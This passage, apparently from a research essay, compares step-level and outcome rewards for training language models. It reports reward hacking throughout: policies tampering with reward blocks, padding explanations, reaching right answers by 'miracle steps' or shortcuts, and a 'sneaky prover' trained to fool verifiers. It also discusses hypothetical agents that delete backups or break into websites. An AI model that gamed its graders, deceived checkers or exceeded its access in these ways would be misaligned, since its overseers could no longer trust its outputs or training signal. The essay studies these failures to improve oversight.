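|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
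| Myopic approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards that the policy can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The myopic policies without decoupling collected apples as intended until they came across a block, and then tampered with it. They didn't create opportunities to tamper. MONA's theorem would predict this, since tampering here takes a single action once the block is within reach.

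Myopia explains only part of the drop from 78% to between 18% and 26%. The myopic policies also received better feedback, because their approval came from a network trained on secure rewards. The experiments with MONA better isolate the effect of myopia, because they kept the rewards the same.

The detector caught every case of tampering by a policy that hadn't trained against it. A policy that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

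Decoupling protects the rating from interference but doesn't improve the supervisor's judgment. The theory assumes that the supervisor rates every query accurately, so decoupling doesn't protect against a step that looks better than it is. It also fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. An example would be an assistant persuading its user that persuasion is good.

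### Choosing where the exploits go

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA exchanges one kind of reward hacking for another. It does nothing to stop single-step hacking, and the policy still has an incentive to make each action look as good as possible. In their post, they justify the exchange by assuming that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous.

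They support the first assumption by pointing out that one action gives the policy fewer ways to undermine the evaluation. Over many steps, the policy can also reach situations that no person has encountered, where nobody knows how reliable the reward is. For the second assumption, they argue that developers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage any one can do. Rewards for distant outcomes also encourage a policy to acquire resources and influence, because these help with almost any goal.

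On this view, optimization pressure still exploits the grader's errors, but relocating it is an improvement because those errors concern single actions.

The collapses of policies trained on PRM scores only partly fit this defence. The exploits needed only one step, and some appeared within 100 training steps, so single-step hacking can be very easy to learn. But the PRM gave high scores to an empty answer and to "Happy Birthday.", which a person could immediately recognize as exploits. The first assumption is more plausible for a careful human overseer than for the trained graders that developers can practically run on every step.

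In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, one commenter asked whether training would just produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. Someone replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu", the next sensible action is to go back. The overseer is unlikely to make the same mistake again right away, so the policy would be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

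This works for occasional lapses, which vary each time, but not for a systematic error, which the overseer makes every time and training turns into a habit. The reply also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of an action, which would expose some errors of both kinds.

### The exchange between Karnofsky and Byrnes

Karnofsky and Byrnes had debated the same tradeoff between risks before the MONA paper appeared. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky describes a system that repeatedly thinks about what to do next and then does it. Auditors occasionally pick a step, have the system generate a few alternatives, and rate them without knowing how they would turn out. Only these ratings train the system.

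He claims only that training doesn't specifically reinforce dangerous behaviour under this approach. If a system steals money and nobody notices, rewarding its profits reinforces the theft. An auditor who rates proposals before anyone acts on them gives no reward for the stolen money.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes grants that process-based supervision solves the problem it sets out to solve. But he expects the system to give increasingly elaborate explanations for steps that look better than they are. These explanations could develop into subtle manipulation, or into outright disinformation where auditors can't check the facts. He largely accepts Karnofsky's answer that this habit doesn't lead to an AI escaping human control, but still has two objections.

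Byrnes argues that an auditor who hasn't followed a project can't tell which steps advance it. Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but to reward it, the auditor must be able to pick it out from perhaps a million similar-looking proposals, which could require repeating much of the project.

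Proposals to gather information are especially hard to judge. If the AI says it needs to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, the auditor can't tell whether it is unsure. Byrnes thinks such a system could lose so much capability that it would achieve nothing significant. He adds that this view depends on his expectations about how future AI will work and may not apply to language models.

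Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA has a drawback. They doubt it could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", a move in a 2016 Go match that expert players at first thought was a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, both for this reason and because the risks from those systems are limited.

The MONA paper also proves that the method's loss of performance is limited under ideal conditions. If the approval equals the future reward that an expert would obtain after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. If the approval is based on the best possible policy, MONA does as well as that policy. Byrnes objects that a real auditor lacks the knowledge to give such approval.

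The only figures here for language models come from short math problems, where the grader can read everything the policy has written. In Uesato and colleagues' 2022 comparison, a grader helped choose among 96 solutions from each policy. The final answer was wrong 12.9% of the time after myopic step training and 12.7% after training on whole solutions selected by an ORM. When each policy gave a single answer, the error rates were 34.4% and 31.2%. Myopic training therefore did only slightly worse, but these problems don't require the kind of context that Byrnes has in mind.

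Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns a goal that agrees with the reward in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. Byrnes points out that a system trained to please auditors benefits from predicting the future, because the auditors' ratings depend partly on what they expect to happen. It could therefore come to care about later events, even though training never rewards them. That goal would ordinarily help it pass audits, so training would strengthen it. The goal might conflict with the reward only in an unfamiliar situation, when it is too late to correct it.

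Karnofsky accepts that this can happen, but thinks it noticeably less likely than harm from a system rewarded for unintended outcomes. Part of the disagreement is about how developers will build powerful AI. Karnofsky hopes it will learn mostly by imitating human text, while Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to play a much larger part. Karnofsky says his argument would hold even then, as long as all the reinforcement came from audits.

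### When a single step is harmful

Karnofsky's answer assumes that a misleading step is merely less useful than it looks. Byrnes challenges this with the example of a system that has unrestricted internet access and must propose the first step of a plan for cheaper lidar. While preparing its proposal, the system breaks into a website and reads a paywalled textbook on reducing manufacturing costs. The textbook improves the proposal, so the auditors rate it highly, which reinforces the break-in.

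No later reward is involved, so myopia doesn't help. Karnofsky replied that the auditors could forbid the system to use a browser or other tools while generating the alternatives they compare. Byrnes's own version of the method goes further and isolates the system from the outside world whenever it is thinking, so any real action has to appear as a proposal that auditors can inspect. With either restriction, Karnofsky's answer still holds in this example, but the protection comes from limiting what the system can do between audits.

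Inspection doesn't help if the harmful step is a proposal that looks good to the overseer. Suppose an agent that maintains a server proposes deleting old files to free up space, and the overseer approves without realizing that they are the only backup. The approval reinforces the proposal, and the agent then deletes the backup. Such harm doesn't require a long plan or an AI that has escaped control.

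Farquhar and colleagues propose choosing steps well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable damage. They admit that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. A step's length is also a poor guide to its effects, since one short command can erase a disk.

Taking small steps also doesn't prevent harm from accumulating. Uesato and colleagues warn that innocuous-looking decisions can have large effects "particularly in aggregate". For instance, a policy that gives slightly misleading medical advice could harm many people even if no single answer did much damage. Karnofsky's answer is therefore most convincing for written mathematics, where a false step does no harm until someone relies on the result, and much less convincing for agents whose steps take effect immediately and can't be undone.

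## Are reasoning steps harder to game than final answers?

Advocates of step rewards can accept that a step score is a proxy and still argue that it is a better proxy than the final answer. Each step contains one small claim that a grader can check against the lines before it. A grader can reject "60 − 12 = 54" by doing one subtraction, but can check the answer "8" only by comparing it with the key.

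If the premises are true and every step follows, the conclusion must be true. A policy therefore can't reach a false conclusion without writing at least one bad step, and a grader that reads every line has a chance to catch it. A right answer doesn't guarantee valid steps, because the policy may have guessed it, recalled it from pretraining or found it by a shortcut. An answer check gives the same reward in each case.

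Step labels also make training more precise. An outcome reward of zero for solution C makes its two correct steps less likely along with the false division, while a step label identifies the division as the error. And a mistake is harder to hide in a single line than in a page.

### Reasoning errors behind right answers

Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers came from bad reasoning. For each of ten models, annotators checked the steps of 200 correctly answered solutions to grade-school problems. The paper's main comparison is between reasoning error rates of 12.4%, its lowest for training on final answers alone, and 3.8%, for its best process-based method. The table shows these and three other results from the same experiment.

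| Policy before reinforcement learning | Reward | Reasoning errors | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | Final answer | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Prompted with five examples | ORM score | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Trained on human solutions | Final answer | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% |
| Trained on human solutions | ORM score | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Trained on human solutions | PRM score | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

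In every row, a grader also chose among 96 solutions to each problem. The grader was a PRM in the last row and an ORM in the others. The low end of each range counts only errors that both annotators marked, and the high end counts errors that either one marked.

The headline comparison changes two things at once, because only the 3.8% policy had trained on worked solutions. The third row separates them with a policy that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers. It made reasoning errors in only 3.7% of cases, about the same as with a PRM. Uesato and colleagues count imitation of human solutions as process-based supervision, so their result supports teaching a model how to reason much more than it supports rewarding steps afterwards.

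The ORM closed most of the gap without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer, as the checkability argument would predict. They also warn that mathematics may be unusual, since a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant steers its users' preferences.

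The ranges suggest that deciding whether a step is acceptable is less mechanical than checking a subtraction, so steps may be less "checkable" than the word implies. For the first policy, both annotators found an error in 2.1% of solutions, while at least one found an error in 22.8%. They disagreed this often even though the problems were grade-school level and they had a reference solution to look at.

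### Step-trained graders with more samples

The best-known result in favour of step labels comes from Lightman and colleagues. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. Their ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, which picks the most common answer. The PRM's lead over both widened as the number of solutions grew.

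If the PRM's errors had been easy to find, drawing more samples should have reduced that lead. But the test used selection rather than reinforcement learning, and choosing the best of 1,860 solutions gives a KL divergence of only about 6.5 nats from the original policy. The graders that collapsed under training might also have held up under this much selection.

The lead also held on 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

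These two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models. They used the large PRM in place of human annotators and trained three graders on identical solutions:

- One learned from the answer key.
- One learned from the large PRM's verdict on each whole solution.
- One learned from the large PRM's verdicts on each step.

Judging each solution as a whole worked noticeably better than checking its final answer against a key. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the key crediting right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Judging each step worked better still. Step verdicts therefore improve on the answer key in two ways, by rejecting lucky answers and by locating the error. Only locating the error needs step labels, because a grader can reject lucky answers with a single score for the whole solution.

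### Miracle steps

Answer checks have since become a prominent way to train reasoning models, and more recent work has examined the faulty reasoning they miss. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 math problems, rewarding only correct answers. Four annotators then examined solutions that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning and sorted 131 flaws into six kinds. One kind is numerical coincidence, such as simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, which happens to give the correct result, 1/4.

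The flaw that interested the researchers most was the "miracle step", in which the correct expression appears without a derivation after some confused working. To find out where it comes from, they made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. The researchers think memorization from pretraining contributes, but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Whatever causes the jump, an answer check reinforces it as strongly as a real derivation.

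They then replaced the answer check with a rubric grader. A larger model wrote a rubric for each problem, for example requiring the solution to justify the link between two steps. A smaller model learned to score solutions against the rubric from 0 to 10. The table shows how often four kinds of flaw occurred in solutions with correct answers after each kind of training.

| Flaw | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
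|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions, such as dividing by x without checking that x ≠ 0 | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The gains were also large by another measure. The share of 2024 AIME problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and soundly reasoned rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

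The last row moved the other way. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer derivations, which offer more opportunities for small mistakes. They deny that the policy was exploiting a preference for length, because longer responses were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). But a grader that overrated length would produce the same correlation. The relevant test is whether longer responses received higher rubric scores.

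Of the solutions to which the rubric grader gave its top score, 17.6% still reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, so longer training would have had something to exploit. Because the grader gave each solution a single score, the experiment is better evidence for grading the reasoning than for grading each step separately. The comparison PRM, the larger ReasonFlux-PRM, was much worse at spotting flawed solutions with right answers, with an F1 score of about 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the rubric grader. ReasonFlux-PRM is also one of the graders against which Ye and colleagues' policy collapsed to zero accuracy.

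### Shortcuts made of valid steps

A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut in which no individual line is wrong. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They use the term "solution hacking" for reaching a correct answer by guessing, searching or extrapolating from a few cases when the problem calls for a derivation. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers were reached this way. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions.

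The study tested finished models and didn't train any, so it shows how much unearned credit an answer check would give, but not how training would change that amount. When the researchers told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer, reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Accuracy counting only answers reached without shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

Some shortcuts in the study are valid reasoning. In its main mathematical example, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby odd numbers and finds six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the multiplication proves the answer. A grader checking validity should accept this solution, even if an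 examiner would have preferred another method.

The percentages are also uncertain because the panel of models that classified the solutions missed 39% of the shortcuts human experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. But experts had found shortcuts in about 35% of the solutions in that sample. If a model took shortcuts less than about 30% of the time, the same error rates would produce more false alarms than misses, and the panel would overcount.

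The study's most serious challenge to the checkability argument is that many shortcuts would pass a step-by-step check. Suppose a chemistry problem asks for an unknown compound. The model retrieves a plausible one from memory, correctly verifies that it matches the data, and stops. Each line is true, but the solution never rules out other compounds. A grader that scores only the written steps has nothing to mark down, because the flaw is a missing step. The logical guarantee still holds, because "therefore it is this compound" doesn't follow from the earlier lines. But to notice that, the grader has to come up with the alternatives, which is much harder than checking a subtraction.

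Some answers are easier to game than others. Shortcuts were least common (16%) on a physics benchmark that is among the hardest in the study, and most common (42%) on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas. If so, a developer could make an outcome reward harder to exploit by choosing problems whose answers are hard to guess.

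### Many attempts at one step

A grader that catches nearly all bad steps can still let through many of them when the policy makes repeated attempts. As an illustration, suppose 5% of wrong steps pass and the policy tries 20 variants of a wrong step, each with an independent chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a grader independently passes each wrong variant of a step 5% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 96% with 64 variants, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. To keep that chance below 5%, the grader could pass only about one wrong step in 1,250. For comparison, an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a policy that guessed 20 different answers at random would have a 2% chance of including the right one.

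Real variants are correlated. A grader that misses or catches one version of an error will probably do the same with the others. This makes the 64% too high for a single step. The correlation is a bigger problem over a whole training run, because training can reinforce a reliable exploit on problem after problem.

The second illustration varies how finely the developer applies the grader. Suppose each solution has ten steps. As in the earlier model of selection, each step's score is its value plus an error. Values and errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a solution's score is the sum of its step scores. A developer who can generate 100 steps could write ten whole solutions and keep the highest-scoring one, or write ten candidates for each step and keep the highest-scoring candidate.

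| Selection | Gain in value | Gain in error | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 whole solutions | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of 10 candidates at each of 10 steps | 10.9 | 10.9 | 14.0 |

Choosing at every step gains about three times (√10) as much real value as choosing among whole solutions, and exploits the grader's errors more by the same factor. Choosing among whole solutions would require roughly a million candidates to match it. The split between value and error is the same in both rows, so finer selection has made the optimization stronger without making the grader better or worse.

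Stronger optimization from the same budget helps when a grader's errors are well behaved, but with errors like those behind the overoptimization curves, it carries the policy ten times as far towards the point where true performance starts to fall. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing after each step raised the final-answer error by 1–2% compared with choosing among whole solutions, though they don't say why. In Rahman and colleagues' training runs, two step-judging graders failed within 100 training steps, while a whole-solution grader lasted about 400. This is consistent with the idea that policies trained on step rewards reach a grader's weak points sooner.

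### When the grader can't check the step

Both illustrations treat the rate at which bad steps pass as a fixed property of the grader, but it depends on the subject. Checking a step can be easier or harder than checking a result:

| Task | Checking a step | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problem | Compare it with the lines before | Compare it with the answer key |
| Answering a question from documents | Read the cited passage | Hard without the sources |
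| Laying out a computer chip | Needs expert design knowledge | Measure power use and area |
| Planning a research project | Experts often disagree | May take years, if it is possible at all |

The two middle rows come from Uesato and colleagues, who recommend outcome rewards where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and step rewards elsewhere. For chip layout, checkability is a reason to reward the outcome. Research planning is less clear, because the lack of a good outcome measure is a reason to reward steps, but the grader has few earlier lines to check a research plan against.

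*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models judge such plans. Experienced AI safety researchers scored model-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart. On these pairs, the estimate for humans is 77%, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 60%.

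Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have been guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models at the time on general benchmarks for agents. This suggests that general ability doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment.

Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, where both proposals addressed the same question, although 18 pairs are too few to prove much. A grader choosing a policy's next step similarly compares alternative ways of pursuing the same goal. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when proposals share a question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it. A policy could learn to exploit that preference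 by restating the question and appearing to address every part of it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort might well improve both, but a grader that scores thousands of steps per training update has to work quickly, so hurried judgment may be closer to what a policy would train against.

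There is also no independent standard of correctness here. *rTaste* (2026), another study of research judgment, points out that people rate proposals without knowing how the research turns out. A grader that matched the experts perfectly would still reward whatever the experts wrongly find promising.

### Training a policy to be checkable

A developer can train the policy to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with grade-school problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether they are correct. In its helpful role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on the new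 solutions, including the incorrect ones it accepted, and the game repeats.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with little time to check the solutions also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on, although no humans took part in the training. By contrast, training only for correct answers made solutions harder for people to evaluate.

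The game addresses a weakness of the PRMs that collapsed, which were not trained on text that a policy had optimized to fool them. But the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's work, so the game produces a model that is good at deceiving them. Because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct, the game requires known answers and can't be used for research proposals, where a checkable style would be most useful.

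### When steps are the better target

An answer key never accepts a wrong answer, an advantage that the checkability argument leaves out. Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions to a problem. Twenty are sound, ten are flawed but reach the right answer, and seventy are flawed and reach a wrong one. The key accepts 30 solutions, ten of them flawed. A step grader has to judge all eighty flawed solutions by their reasoning. If it accepts every sound solution, it must reject more than 87.5% of the flawed ones to let through fewer than the key does.

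Step graders need to be more accurate on harder problems to do better than an answer key. Suppose that of 100 solutions, one is sound, two reach the right answer by luck and 97 are wrong. The answer key wrongly accepts only the two lucky solutions, so the step grader has to catch about 98% of the flawed solutions to do better. Lucky and recalled answers are therefore a reason to use step rewards only where they are common compared with wrong answers.

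Few of the graders discussed so far are that accurate. When Zhang and colleagues tested graders on flawed solutions with right answers, the best open grader, the Qwen PRM, missed nearly half of them. A grader's accuracy also has to be judged at the end of training, after the policy has had thousands of chances to find what the grader overlooks.

A step-level reward has to penalize missing steps as well as false ones. Otherwise the policy can stop early, solve an easier problem or leave alternatives unexamined without writing anything false. The evidence for or against each step also has to be in the text that the grader reads. Written arithmetic includes that evidence, but a claim to have run an experiment doesn't unless the grader can also see the record. Evidence that a research direction is promising isn't in the text.

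When there is no answer key, the alternative to rewarding steps is usually to have someone judge the finished work, and that judge can be fooled too. Steps are then the better target if people judge them more reliably than they judge the whole. This is plausible for a long proof, where a reader can check each line without being able to grasp the whole argument at once. The reverse may be true for a research programme, because a judge can examine the results of a completed experiment but only the reasoning behind a proposal.

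## How a grader's errors determine the damage

Researchers usually infer reward hacking from a fall in final-answer accuracy, because nobody knows what score each piece of reasoning deserved. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program computes that score exactly. They trained the same policy against this exact grader and against seven kinds of flawed grader, and tracked the true score throughout training. If grading the reasoning were harmful in itself, the exact grader should also do damage.

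### A task with a known true score

The task concerns access control for AI agents. A program called a gate reads ten features of a request, such as the user's role and whether a message contains passwords, and allows or blocks the request according to a list of rules. The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

There are only 124,416 possible requests, so another program can check all of them to find out which features mattered. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever the other features are. The set is minimal if removing any one feature would leave the decision undetermined. For example, if a gate blocks interns from sending passwords to public websites, the role, the contents and the destination form a minimal sufficient reason for blocking such a request.

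The exact reward compares the features that the explanation cites with the minimal reasons:

- Precision is the fraction of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason.
- Recall is the fraction of a minimal reason that the explanation cites. If there are several minimal reasons, the best-covered one counts.

The reward is the F1 score of the two, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Each explanation gets a single score, so the experiment tests rewards for reasoning but not separate credit for each step. Still, each cited feature is roughly like a step, and F1 combines them into one score. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to a literal step reward because it scores each action, using an algorithm that can already solve the task. But according to Arunkumar and colleagues, it doesn't study what happens when that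 algorithm is flawed.

Late in one training run, the policy cited eight features, including the only three that mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its F1 was about 0.55. A grader that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives this explanation full marks, because they are still enough when irrelevant features are added.

### Selection error

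Each flawed grader changes one part of the exact one:

- The outcome-only grader checks only whether the explanation states the right decision.
- The sufficiency grader measures how far the cited features settle the decision.
- The recall-only grader leaves out precision.
- The noisy grader randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
- The coarse grader can't distinguish related features, such as three flags describing a message's contents.
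- The outdated grader uses a version of the gate with one rule missing.
- The LLM judge uses a language model, Claude Haiku, to decide which features an explanation cites.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each grader's selection error on prepared explanations. Selection error is the probability that a grader gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations whose true scores differ. A tie counts as half an error, and choosing at random gives a selection error of 0.5. A grader is optimistic if its scores are higher than the true scores on average, and pessimistic if they are lower.

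Here is an invented case in which three features matter:

| Features cited | Exact | Recall-only | Outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that matter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| The three plus five others | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

The recall-only grader correctly ranks the first explanation above the second, ties the first with the third, and wrongly ranks the third above the second. Its selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.5. The outcome-only grader ties all three, so its selection error is also 0.5. The two graders would still train the policy differently, because ties give it no signal, while the recall-only grader rewards a padded explanation more than a slightly incomplete one.

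### What happened in training

The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, first imitated another model's explanations and then trained for 150 steps against one grader. Its true score started at 0.731. The table shows final true scores on gates it had not trained on, with two numbers where there were two runs.

| Grader | Selection error | Average error | Steps with no learning signal | Final true score |
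|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | none | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | optimistic | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | 0.066 | pessimistic | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | pessimistic | 0 | 0.821 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | pessimistic | 26 | 0.865 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | pessimistic | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | optimistic | 75 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | optimistic | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
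| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | pessimistic | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | optimistic | 137 | 0.714 |

The exact grader raised the true score to a mean of 0.871. In the first run with the sufficiency grader, the grader's own score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter in both runs, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the padding.

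In 137 of the 150 steps, the outcome-only grader gave all eight explanations in the group the same reward, so subtracting the group's average left zero and the policy had no signal to learn from. The final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score. This is a weak test of outcome rewards in general, because the prompt already contained the decision that the policy had to state. On a hard math problem, some answers in a group would be right and others wrong, so their rewards would differ.

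At the start of training, the LLM judge's scores averaged 0.884 while the true average was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected hacking. It didn't occur, and the policy ended at 0.865. Inflation that affects every explanation in a group equally cancels out, and the judge seldom ranked explanations wrongly. But the same judge's scores had averaged too low on the prepared explanations, so whether a grader scores too high or too low can depend on the texts used to test it.

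### The strong reading

These results count against the strong reading of the objection, that step rewards do as much harm as outcome rewards. Every run used the same policy, task and number of training steps. All but one of the graders scored the reasons, yet the final true scores ranged from 0.639 to 0.905. The damage came from the gap between the grader's score and the true score, not from grading the reasoning itself. The middle reading still stands, since training with the sufficiency and recall-only graders did push the policy toward those graders' errors.

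The study uses the exact reward as the true objective, so by definition the policy could not hack it. The informative result is that, after training on this reward, the policy explained unfamiliar gates better and cited fewer features.

F1 is also only one definition of a good explanation. Arunkumar and colleagues tested six models on five real access-control programs that none of the models had trained on. The model that had learned to pad got the highest average F1, 0.779, although its precision was among the lowest. The differences in F1 were within the margin of error, but they suggest that citing nearly everything earns a high F1 on those programs, so a grader can compute F1 perfectly and still encourage padding.

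### Optimistic and pessimistic graders

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the exact grader's mean final score minus the score reached with the flawed grader. They fitted it with a simple formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × fraction of steps with a learning signal

The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. The proposed explanation is that an optimistic grader overrates some bad behaviour that the policy can learn, so training moves towards it. A pessimistic grader underrates good behaviour, which wastes part of the signal but doesn't give the policy an easier way to earn reward.

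Optimistic graders did not do more total damage in these runs. The grader with 15% noise had about the same selection error as the sufficiency grader and did about as much damage. The optimistic graders look worse only after adjusting for the many steps where they gave no signal.

A second implementation gives clearer evidence. The sufficiency grader caused damage of 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs and the recall-only grader caused 0.122, while 15% noise caused only 0.018 and 0.012. But all the pessimistic graders with large selection errors made random mistakes, whereas the optimistic ones made the same mistakes every time, so the experiment can't show whether optimism or consistent mistakes make a grader dangerous.

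The size of the damage didn't replicate either. In ten runs of the second implementation, the sufficiency grader's damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters. Giving a weaker model more practice before reinforcement learning raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, so a policy may need some competence before it can exploit a grader.

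No model had more than about 4 billion parameters, the damage measurements come from one family of tasks, and several graders in the original experiment had only one run each. An accurate grader also doesn't guarantee successful training. In one run with the exact grader and an earlier, less stable training method, the true score fell to 0.401.

### Random errors

Other work from 2026 helps separate optimism from regularity, although it mostly tests graders of answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a grader that accepts a wrong response with probability a (a false positive) and rejects a right one with probability b (a false negative), at random. A right response then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

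J = 1 − a − b

Training favours right responses if J is positive, wrong ones if J is negative, and neither if J is zero. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, J is 0.5. When the errors are independent, the selection error between a right and a wrong response is (1 − J)/2, or 0.25 in this example. Training therefore favours right responses whenever the selection error is below one half.

In this idealized model, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Experiments on Python problems found the predicted change of direction at J = 0. With a limited training budget, slower learning can still produce a worse policy.

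In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also trained policies to write Python programs. For each group of responses to the same problem, they reversed all the test results with some probability. Average performance stayed within one percentage point of training on correct results at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses.

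Reversing every result in a group flips the sign of that group's update. At a noise rate of p, the average update is therefore 1 − 2p times the correct one, so 20% noise leaves 60% of the signal. Errors that differed within a group did more harm. The best score was 0.900 without noise. At a noise rate of 10%, it was 0.891 when whole groups were reversed and 0.864 when each response's result was reversed independently.

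This also helps explain why 15% noise was so harmful in the gates experiment. The noise applied separately to each of ten features, so it corrupted about 80% of the explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their favourable result doesn't cover persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's score kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.871.

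### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic grading errors. The policies solved sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the researchers added one kind of error at a time to a perfect answer check.

| Error in the answer check | Accuracy, Qwen3 1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
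| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
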